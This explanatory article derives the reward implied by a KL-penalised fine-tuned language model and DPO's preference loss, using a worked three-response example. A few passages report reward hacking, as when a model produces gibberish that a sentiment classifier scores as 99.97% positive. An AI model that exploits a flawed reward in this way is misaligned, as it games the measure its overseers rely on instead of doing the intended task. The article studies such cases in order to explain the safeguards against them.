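# The reward implied by a fine-tuned language model: log-probability ratios, the reference model and the KL coefficient

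## What are a policy, a reference model and a KL penalty?

Fine-tuning adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text towards the responses its developers want. Much of it uses a reward, which is a number that scores each response, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Together, the reward and penalty determine which model is best, and a short formula gives that model exactly. The formula also works in reverse. Given the probabilities that a model assigns to a response before and after fine-tuning, one can compute a reward for which the tuned model would be best. Researchers call this the implicit reward, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, depends on it.

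### Language models as policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling one, appending it and repeating the step produces a response, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

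Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens. For each prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so the model defines a distribution over whole responses. There are far too many possible responses to write that distribution out, but it is easy to sample from it and to compute the probability of any one response. In practice people use the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum over tokens.

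In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the term to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy, so it is written π.

### From examples to a reward

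Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights so that it gives high probability to each next token in a very large collection of text. A pretrained model continues text plausibly, but the continuation may not be useful. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model further in the same way on a smaller set of good examples. For this step, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary written by the poster.

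Stiennon and colleagues point out that supervised training on examples does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate the poor examples along with the good ones. A judgement of quality therefore has to come from another source, usually people comparing responses.

Asking people to compare responses works better than asking them to score each one out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues tried scores from 1 to 10 and found that good labelers used the scale differently and that scores drifted as the model's output changed, so they asked people to pick the best of four responses instead. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 pairwise comparisons. Even with carefully trained labelers, the comparisons were noisy. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers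 agreed with one another 73% of the time.

Turning comparisons into a reward requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response with a reward 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one with a reward 3 higher wins 95% of the time. Stanford's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a textbook on learning from preferences, explains that the Elo ratings of chess players come from the same model, updated one game at a time. The chapter also warns that such assumptions about human judgement may not hold in practice.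 Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, and comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an added constant.

An explicit reward model is a separate network that estimates r. Developers usually start from a copy of the supervised model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They train it to minimise −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other)) over the collected pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response 1 lower. In the second case, training moves the weights to correct the order.

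### What happens when training maximises reward alone

The model that fine-tuning starts from is called the reference model, written π_ref. It is usually the supervised model, and it stays frozen while training changes a copy of it. A toy case is enough to see how it interacts with a reward. Suppose that for one prompt only three responses are possible, A, B and C, with these reference probabilities and rewards:

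| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 |

The reference model mostly gives A, the worst of the three, and gives C only one time in twenty. Its expected reward, the average over many samples, is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.40.

Suppose training maximises only expected reward. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to C raises the average by 0.03, and moving one from B to C raises it by 0.02. These gains never shrink, so training stops only when C has probability 1 and the expected reward is 3. The optimum doesn't depend on the starting probabilities, so it would be the same even if the reference model had given C a one-in-a-million chance.

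Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. It is a separate problem from a faulty reward. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly and C were the best response, a model that could produce only C would have lost its variety and any indication of its uncertainty. Korbak and colleagues concede that one might want only the best output for a task like translation, but they argue that the full distribution is still worth keeping, partly because it gives a usable measure of confidence.

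With a real reward model, the result is usually worse than a lack of variety, because the highest-scoring text may not be good text. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to continue passages from novels, and rewarded it using a classifier that rated text as positive or negative. Without any penalty, the model answered quite different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. The classifier had been trained on Amazon product reviews and was unreliable on gibberish. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many responses, produced different gibberish. This suggests that the trained model needs to be kept close to ordinary language, and that encouraging variety is not enough.

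### The KL penalty

The remedy is to charge the policy for its distance from the reference model. The objective becomes: choose π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over responses that the policy itself generates (and, in real training, over many prompts). The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

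KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), summed over all responses y

The log-ratio of a response y to a prompt x is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. It is positive for responses that fine-tuning has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if the policy can produce a response to which the reference model gives zero probability.

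Log-ratios computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. A log-ratio of one nat means the policy makes a response about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does. Differences in nats add up quickly over a text. For their sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats over continuations of about 24 tokens, which makes a typical continuation about 22,000 times as likely under the tuned model as under the original.

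The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. Its size means little without the scale of the reward, which is one reason Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to a variance of 1. In a summarisation task they then set β to 0.1, so the penalty for each nat was a tenth of a standard deviation of reward.

Applied to the toy case with β = 1, the objective gives a different ranking of policies from the one that reward alone gave:

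| Policy (probabilities of A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL in nats | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Everything on C (0, 0, 1) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Part of A moved to C (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) | 1.30 | 0.46 | 0.84 |

A policy that puts all its probability on C has a KL divergence of log(1/0.05), almost exactly 3 nats, from the reference model, and the resulting penalty cancels the whole reward. The unchanged reference model would score higher, and a policy that moves only part of the way toward C would score higher still. If β were below about 0.87, the policy that always chooses C would beat the unchanged reference model.

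Reinforcement learning algorithms include the penalty in the reward. Each sampled response receives r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which lowers the reward for responses the policy makes more likely than the reference model does and raises it for those it makes less likely. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most implementations apply the reward r(x, y) once, at the end of the response, and spread the penalty over the tokens.

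### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates its use on language models. KL control, a branch of control theory that Emanuel Todorov, Hilbert Kappen and others developed from the 2000s, studies agents that maximise a reward while staying close to a given prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, but it produced dull tunes, with 63% of notes in overlong repetitions. They then fine-tuned it on a reward based on rules of composition while keeping it close to the original network, whose probabilities served as the prior.

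The researchers needed the prior because they considered their own reward an incomplete measure of a good melody. One KL-control variant brought repeated notes down to 0.02%, and listeners preferred its melodies to those of the original network. A version trained on the rules alone drifted until the original network gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what notes chosen at random from the 38 possible actions would get. In a second experiment, on strings that encode molecules, the network scored well by writing a single "N" or a long run of carbon atoms. The KL penalty was not enough to prevent this, so the researchers had to add further terms to the reward.

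Jaques and colleagues wrote the trade-off as E[r]/c − KL, the same objective with c in place of β. Ziegler and colleagues adopted this penalty and applied it to a large pretrained language model with a reward learned from human preferences. They also made the penalty part of the task, asking labelers to judge only style and relying on closeness to the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty and gave two reasons that later papers repeat. It acts as an entropy bonus that stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

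An accident in the same project showed how limited that help is. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but because the penalty was reversed too, the model kept writing natural language while it optimised for the worst ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

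Later work supports having a modest penalty. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, human ratings were best with a coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. As of 2026, a KL penalty against a reference model remains the most common way of restraining reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The same objective also applies when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, but *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods in this setting drop the penalty to allow larger changes. The objective above does not describe the training of models trained without the penalty, so anything inferred from it about their rewards needs a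 separate justification.

### Two directions

Where the objective applies, it links a reference model, a reward and a tuned policy. The forward problem is to find the policy that scores highest, given the reference probabilities, the rewards and β. In the toy case, the partial move to C beat both extremes, but there are infinitely many other ways to divide the probability, so we can't try them all. The exact solution is the reference model reweighted by the rewards.

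Now suppose we work backwards, knowing the probabilities of A, B and C before and after fine-tuning but not the rewards. We then look for rewards that would make the tuned policy the best possible one. DPO uses the solution to train a model from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

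## Why is the best policy under a KL penalty a Bayesian posterior?

A few lines of algebra give the best policy and how far every other policy falls short of it, including the partial move to C that scored 0.84 in the toy case with β = 1. The best policy has the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, with the reference model as the prior belief.

### Solving for the best policy

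Each prompt contributes its own term to the objective, so we can fix one prompt x and solve for it alone. With the reward and the penalty inside a single average, the score of a policy is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], summed over all responses y

The reward r equals β log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

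This sum resembles a KL divergence between the policy and the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β), a factor that grows with the reward. The products are not yet a distribution, because they do not add up to one. In the toy case with β = 1 they are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 for A, 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68 for B and 0.05 × 20.1 = 1.00 for C, which makes 2.38. This total is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

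Dividing the products by Z gives a proper distribution, π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The last step replaces the product inside the logarithm with Z · π*. Since log Z is the same for every response and the policy's probabilities add up to one, it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and its score is β log Z.

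Lambert takes the same route in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a lecture from his course on RLHF. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof and notes that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimum in 2019 without deriving it. The argument involves no training algorithm. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) stresses that the formula follows from the objective, whether developers train with DPO or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF.

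If rewards are finite, the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference model can produce. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* proves this by starting from a policy that gives some such response zero probability and adding a tiny amount. The change in reward is proportional to the amount added, while the reduction in KL divergence shrinks more slowly as that amount shrinks, so for a small enough amount the reduction outweighs any loss of reward. A response that the reference model cannot produce keeps zero probability under any finite reward, since zero times exp(r/β) is still zero.

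Applying the formula to the toy case at three values of β gives these policies:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference, in nats | Score (β log Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 | 1.56 |

We can check the algebra with the β = 1 row. Expected reward minus penalty is 1.55 − 0.68 = 0.87, which equals log Z = log 2.38. The hand-made policy with 0.35 on C therefore scored only 0.03 below the maximum. As β falls, the exponential factors grow further apart and the optimal policy concentrates on C. At β = 0.5 it gives C 89% of the probability, compared with 5% under the reference model.

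### Two KL divergences with different jobs

The derivation contains two KL divergences, and it is easy to confuse them. KL(π, π_ref) is the penalty in the original objective, and it measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. KL(π, π*) appears only after the algebra, and it measures how far the policy still is from the optimum. For β = 1:

| Policy (probabilities of A, B, C) | KL(π, π_ref) | KL(π, π*) | Score |
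|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Part of A moved to C (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Optimum π* (0.29, 0.29, 0.42) | 0.68 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Everything on C (0, 0, 1) | 3.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

In every row, the score and KL(π, π*) add up to log Z, apart from rounding, so raising the score brings the policy closer to π*. The penalty, KL(π, π_ref), instead measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so it rises from zero during a successful training run.

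### The same formula as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says that the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is its prior probability, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. To fit fine-tuning into this form, researchers introduce an optimality variable O, which equals 1 when a response counts as optimal and 0 otherwise, and they assume that

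p(O = 1 | x, y) = exp(r(x, y)/β)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a response, given that it is optimal:

p(y | x, O = 1) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This posterior is π*, the best policy. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood that a response is optimal, and Z is the evidence, the overall probability that a response drawn from the reference model is optimal.

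Since no probability can exceed 1, the assumption works only if no reward is positive. The standard fix is to subtract the highest reward from all of them, which turns the rewards 0, 1 and 3 in the toy case into −3, −2 and 0. With β = 1, the chance of being optimal is then 5% for A, 14% for B and 100% for C. Suppose we draw 1,000 responses from the reference model and keep each one with that probability. We keep about 35 of the 700 As, 34 of the 250 Bs and all 50 Cs. The 119 that remain are 29% A, 29% B and 42% C, the same proportions as π*. So we can sample from the posterior by sampling from the reference model and keeping each response with a probability that depends on its reward.

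Korbak and colleagues, who argued for this reading of RLHF in a 2022 paper, give an example in which the likelihood is already a probability. The reward is the log of a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r) is that estimated probability, and π* is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

Bayesian statistics also has a name for the training objective. Exact posteriors are often too hard to compute, so statisticians choose a family of manageable distributions and look for the member closest to the posterior, a method called variational inference. They do it by raising a lower bound on the log of the evidence. Here the bound comes from multiplying and dividing by π and using the fact that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs:

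log p(O = 1 | x) = log Σ π · (π_ref · exp(r/β) / π) ≥ Σ π · log(π_ref · exp(r/β) / π) = E[r]/β − KL(π, π_ref)

The right-hand side is J(π)/β, the RLHF objective in nats. With the shifted rewards, the log evidence in the toy case is log 0.119 = −2.13. The reference model gives a bound of −2.60, the partial move gives −2.16, and only π* reaches −2.13. The gap between the bound and the log evidence is always KL(π, π*). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps and describes it as mathematically the same argument that justifies variational inference in general.

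### What Korbak and colleagues conclude from it

The algebra is undisputed, but it doesn't determine which description is more useful. Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian one is better because it explains why the KL penalty works.

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" starts from distribution collapse, in which a model's text becomes less fluent, less diverse and more repetitive. It cites cases in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. It argues that better exploration would not help, because a system that sampled every possible text equally often would still end up with a single answer. Plain reward maximisation treats a language model as a way to choose one action, and the KL penalty can look like an ad hoc addition. In the Bayesian version, the penalty is part of the objective from the start because variational inference requires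 it, and the posterior keeps whatever variety is consistent with the evidence.

The second argument is practical. The Bayesian view separates fine-tuning into two decisions, choosing a target distribution (modelling) and choosing how to sample from it (inference). Exponentiating a reward is only one way to set the target. If a dialogue system must never curse, one can define b(y) = 0 for responses that contain a curse word and b(y) = 1 otherwise, and take π* = π_ref · b / Z. (The paper swaps these two values of b, which would produce a model that always curses.) Cursing responses then have probability zero, and all the others keep their relative probabilities. In the toy case, a rule against A would leave B with 0.83 and C with 0.17, the same five-to-one ratio as before.

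Once the target is fixed, there are several ways to approximate it. KL-penalised reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. For the no-curse rule, discarding unacceptable responses and sampling again reaches the same target without changing the model, but it wastes samples. Choosing a target and approximating it are separate steps, so a model may behave badly because the target was wrong or because training never got close to it. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak extends the idea to pretraining by having a model imitate Internet text conditioned on scores for how well the text fits human preferences. He reports that feedback from the start of pretraining tends to work better than feedback only during fine-tuning.

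### Forward and reverse KL, and the double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues' third argument relies on a method that minimises a divergence but is not reinforcement learning. KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure the distance between a policy π and its target π*. RLHF minimises the reverse KL, KL(π, π*), which averages over the policy's responses, whereas the forward KL, KL(π*, π), averages over the target's.

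Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy matches the target, so they differ only when the policy can't match it exactly. In the toy case, the policy that always gives C has a reverse KL of 0.86 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it never gives A, which the target sometimes does. Minimizing forward KL therefore strongly favors covering every response the target gives, but this can lead to a bad policy. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives an example in which actions −1 and +1 earn high rewards, 0 earns a low one, and the policy can have only one peak. Minimizing forward KL puts the peak at 0, the worst of the three actions, while minimizing reverse KL puts it at one of the good ones.

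*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduces generative distributional control (GDC), a method that uses the forward KL and imposes conditions on a model's output as a whole. In one example, every text must be about sports and half of the texts must mention a female character. Among all distributions that satisfy the conditions, GDC chooses the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, which the paper shows is unique. For conditions that each text must meet, this distribution is the original model times b, where b is 1 when a text meets all of them and 0 otherwise. For conditions on proportions, it is the original model times exp(λ · φ(y)), where φ marks the relevant feature and the method adjusts the number λ until the proportion is right.

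Z is unknown, so we can't sample from the target directly. GDC instead samples from an available model, weights each sample by the ratio of the unnormalised target to that model's probability, and trains the policy to make heavily weighted samples more likely. Maximising the average weight as if it were a reward would achieve nothing. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that this average, taken under the policy, is Z for every policy.

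Korbak and colleagues call this, together with distribution collapse, a double dissociation. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation degenerates, while divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning works about as well as RLHF. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, and that reward maximisation is only another way of describing the same process.

The first half of this is convincing. The second half is weaker, because GDC still needs a rule that marks which texts are wanted, and that rule plays the same role in the target distribution as a reward. The two methods can even have the same target. For example, if a tenth of the original model's texts mention a female character, a reward of log 9 (about 2.2) for mentioning one raises that share to one half when β = 1. An RLHF designer would have to find that number, whereas GDC computes it. Korbak,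 Dymetman and colleagues draw a more moderate conclusion than the double dissociation suggests. They place KL-penalised training between reward maximisation and distribution matching, and they show that both approaches suffer from noisy gradient estimates. Subtracting a baseline from each weight, a standard remedy in reinforcement learning, made GDC more stable and let it learn from fewer samples.

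### Control as inference

The Bayesian interpretation of RLHF is a special case of an older approach called control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem of inferring probabilities. Levine traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the state of a system could also solve certain control problems. The same family includes KL control, from which the KL penalty came, and the maximum entropy method that Brian Ziebart and others used to infer people's rewards from their behaviour.

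In Levine's version, each step in a sequence of actions has an optimality variable, which is true with probability exp(r), and the policy is the distribution over actions given that every step was optimal. He assumes that all actions are equally likely beforehand, so this policy maximises reward plus entropy. RLHF replaces the uniform prior with a language model, which turns the entropy bonus into a KL penalty.

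In the general theory, an action can have random consequences, and conditioning on success then changes their probabilities too. The resulting policy favours dangerous gambles, as though the agent could choose to be lucky. Levine avoids this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change. The problem doesn't arise when a language model writes a single response, because the next state is just the text so far plus the token it chose. It returns when the model uses tools or holds a conversation, because tool outputs and the other person's replies come from outside the model.

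### How far the analogy holds

Ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on something observed, but in RLHF developers assume that O = 1 and choose the formula that links it to the reward. The posterior therefore does not express a degree of belief about the world. For example, π*(C) = 0.42 means that the optimal policy produces C 42% of the time, not that C has a 42% chance of being the best response, since C is certain to have the highest reward.

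*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example in which the control-as-inference formula explores too little because it has no term for the value of information. One action gives a reward of 1, a second gives either always +2 or always −2 with equal probability, and many others give slightly less than 1. An agent with a long future should try the second action once, because one try reveals its reward for good. The formula uses only that action's average reward, which is 0, so with 100 actions and a temperature of 1 it would choose the action about once in 270 attempts.

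Uncertainty about the reward is also a problem for language models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies the optimality variable to a response with a range of possible rewards and derives an effective reward of β log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the average reward. If a response is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 and β = 1, its effective reward is 1.43, although its average reward is 1. Under a literal Bayesian reading, this response is therefore better than one that is certainly worth 1.4. A developer who suspects that the reward model is unreliable on unusual text would want to favor the certain response.

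The evidence term, Z, is also hard to interpret. In the toy case, Z was 2.38 with the original rewards and 0.119 after subtracting 3 from each, and it would be 0.044 after subtracting 4. All three sets of rewards give the same π*, so the "probability that a response is optimal" depends on an arbitrary constant. Levine notes that one can drop the optimality variable and use exp(r) as an unnormalised weight without changing the result.

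The status of β is a more serious problem. In ordinary statistics, a likelihood comes from an account of how the data arose, which leaves no free exponent to adjust. Here the developer picks β, and the same prior and rewards give A a probability of 0.52 or 0.03 depending on that choice. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues call β a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning". *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) more carefully describes π* as a Gibbs posterior, the result of a generalised Bayesian update in which a pseudo-likelihood replaces a real one. That description is accurate, but it is incompatible with the claim that the evidence alone determines the answer.

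Training only approximates π*. The posterior may lie outside the distributions the network can represent, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that many practical algorithms, including PPO-style ones, optimise a surrogate for the objective. The identity J = β log Z − β KL(π, π*) would give the remaining KL divergence from π* if Z were known, but Z is hard to estimate. In the toy case at β = 0.5, C contributes 89% of Z but appears in only one reference sample in twenty. With real text, the responses that contribute most to Z may never be sampled.

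In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) accept the Bayesian view but object that it derives a loss without saying how to minimise it. Sampling text is not differentiable, so developers still need reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, which are notoriously unstable. When Mukobi and colleagues swept over training settings, 37% of their RLHF runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward. Their alternative samples a batch of responses, keeps the ones the reward model scores highest, and trains on those by supervised learning with a KL penalty. It raised the reward in 85% of runs. These results are evidence about stability, from one group's implementation on 7-billion-parameter models. They do not confirm the formula for π*, because keeping only the top responses is a different target from weighting every response by exp(r/β).

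Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. It does not explain why expected reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training, and it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also takes the reward model as given. Real reward models are imperfect proxies that a policy can exploit, and they reflect the judgements of the particular people hired to compare responses, who often disagree. Conditioning the language model on the reward therefore also conditions it on those flaws.

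## How does DPO recover a reward from two sets of probabilities?

The posterior formula gives the best policy for a given reward, but it can also be solved for the reward. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, and used the result to train language models on preference pairs without reinforcement learning.

### Solving the formula for the reward

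Taking the logarithm of both sides of the posterior formula turns its products into sums:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Moving the reward to one side and multiplying by β gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second depends on the prompt but not on the response. For the toy case with β = 1, the calculation looks like this:

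| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio plus log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.294 | −0.87 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.285 | 0.13 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.421 | 2.13 | 3 |

The log-ratios differ from the original rewards, but the gaps between them are the same, with B 1 above A and C 2 above B. Adding log Z (0.87) to each log-ratio gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Someone with only the two models could not do this, because computing Z requires the rewards. Even to recover the gaps, they would need to know the β used in training, because using β = 2 with the same two models would double every gap.

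The formula returns a reward for any two models that give every response a nonzero probability, even if nobody trained the second one on preferences. So getting a reward from the formula is not evidence that training optimised that reward. The connection is closer in DPO, because training fits the implicit reward directly to people's choices.

### From preferences to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the solved formula for each of them gives

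P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) + β log Z(x) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) − β log Z(x) )

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two log Z terms are equal and cancel. The chance that a person prefers one response to the other then depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to those responses. This makes the method practical, because Z is hard to estimate.

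DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and adjusts its weights to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the loss on one pair is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

and training minimises its average over all the pairs. This is the loss for an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model. At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, every log-ratio is zero and the loss on any pair is 0.69. At the optimum of the toy case, a pair in which someone preferred C to B has a loss of −log σ(2.13 − 0.13), or 0.13.

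The same substitution works for rankings of several responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as choosing the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to exp(r), so Z cancels again. In the toy case, the full ranking C, B, A has probability 0.62, whether computed from the original rewards or from the log-ratios.

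In the standard procedure, developers sample pairs of responses from the reference model, have people choose between them, and then minimise the loss. Public preference datasets often come from a model that is no longer available. Rafailov and colleagues then first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, to bring it closer to the model that produced the data.

### What a training step does

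The gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β · w · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ], where w = σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) )

Here r̂ is the current implicit reward. Training moves the weights against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The weight w is the probability that the current implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start. If the implicit reward already places the preferred response 2 higher, w falls to 0.12 and the pair has little further effect, while if it places the preferred response 2 lower, w is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler method without this weight can make the model degenerate. (The appendix of their paper prints the two rewards inside w in the wrong order, which would put the most weight on pairs that are already right. The main text has the correct version.)

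The weight also explains how yes-or-no choices can determine the size of a reward difference. If C has a reward of 3 and A has a reward of 0, people who compare them many times choose C 95.3% of the time and A 4.7% of the time. Once the implicit rewards of C and A differ by 3, each choice of C has a weight of 0.047 and each choice of A has a weight of 0.953. Choices of C widen the gap with a total push of 0.953 × 0.047, and choices of A narrow it with a total push of 0.047 × 0.953, so the two cancel and the gap stays at 3.

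The recovered gap therefore depends on how often people choose the worse response. If C won every comparison, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. This happens easily with real data, such as the dialogue dataset in the DPO paper, which has a single label for each pair. A sufficiently flexible model could increase the gaps there without limit. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found this tendency in DPO's implicit rewards. A variant called IPO avoids it by training towards a fixed margin between the two responses.

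### Improving on the reference model's odds

The quantity inside σ contains four log-probabilities, and grouping them by model instead of by response gives another way to read the loss:

β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) − log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ]

The first term is the policy's log-odds for the preferred response against the other, and the second is the reference model's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls the result reference-corrected log-odds. The result depends on how much the policy raises the odds above those the reference model already gave, so a response does not score higher just because it was likely under the reference model.

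Even after perfect training, a policy can produce the less preferred response more often, which can look like a failure. In the toy case, people prefer B to A in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The reference model gives B a probability of 0.25 and A a probability of 0.70, so its odds of B against A are about 0.36 to 1. The reward gap multiplies these odds by 2.72, which gives 0.97 to 1. The trained policy therefore still produces A slightly more often than B, although the implicit reward correctly places B 1 higher.

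Yang and colleagues regard such cases as a flaw in the derivation. They argue that substituting π* into the Bradley–Terry model is valid only if π* gives the preferred response the higher probability, which requires the reference model's log-odds for that response to exceed −(reward gap)/β. In the toy case, the log-odds of B against A are −1.03 and the threshold is −1, so the condition narrowly fails. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives when the condition fails.

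The algebra does not support that conclusion. Log Z cancels for any finite rewards and any reference odds, and the policy that satisfies the Bradley–Terry equation in the toy case is still the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues note that RLHF also produces a policy that favours the less preferred response, as the best trade-off between reward and penalty. The weight w is 0.5 at the start whatever the reference model's odds, and it declines as the policy approaches the optimum, which undercuts their argument that a weakening gradient traps the policy in this region. Their example does show that a policy's implicit reward can match people's preferences when its output does not. Their remedy constrains the optimal policy to favour the preferred response. A developer may well want that, but it changes the target of training and does not repair an error in DPO.

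### Which reward comes back

Without log Z, the reward is known only up to a term that depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. In the toy case, the rewards (0, 1, 3), (10, 11, 13) and (−0.87, 0.13, 2.13) are all equivalent.

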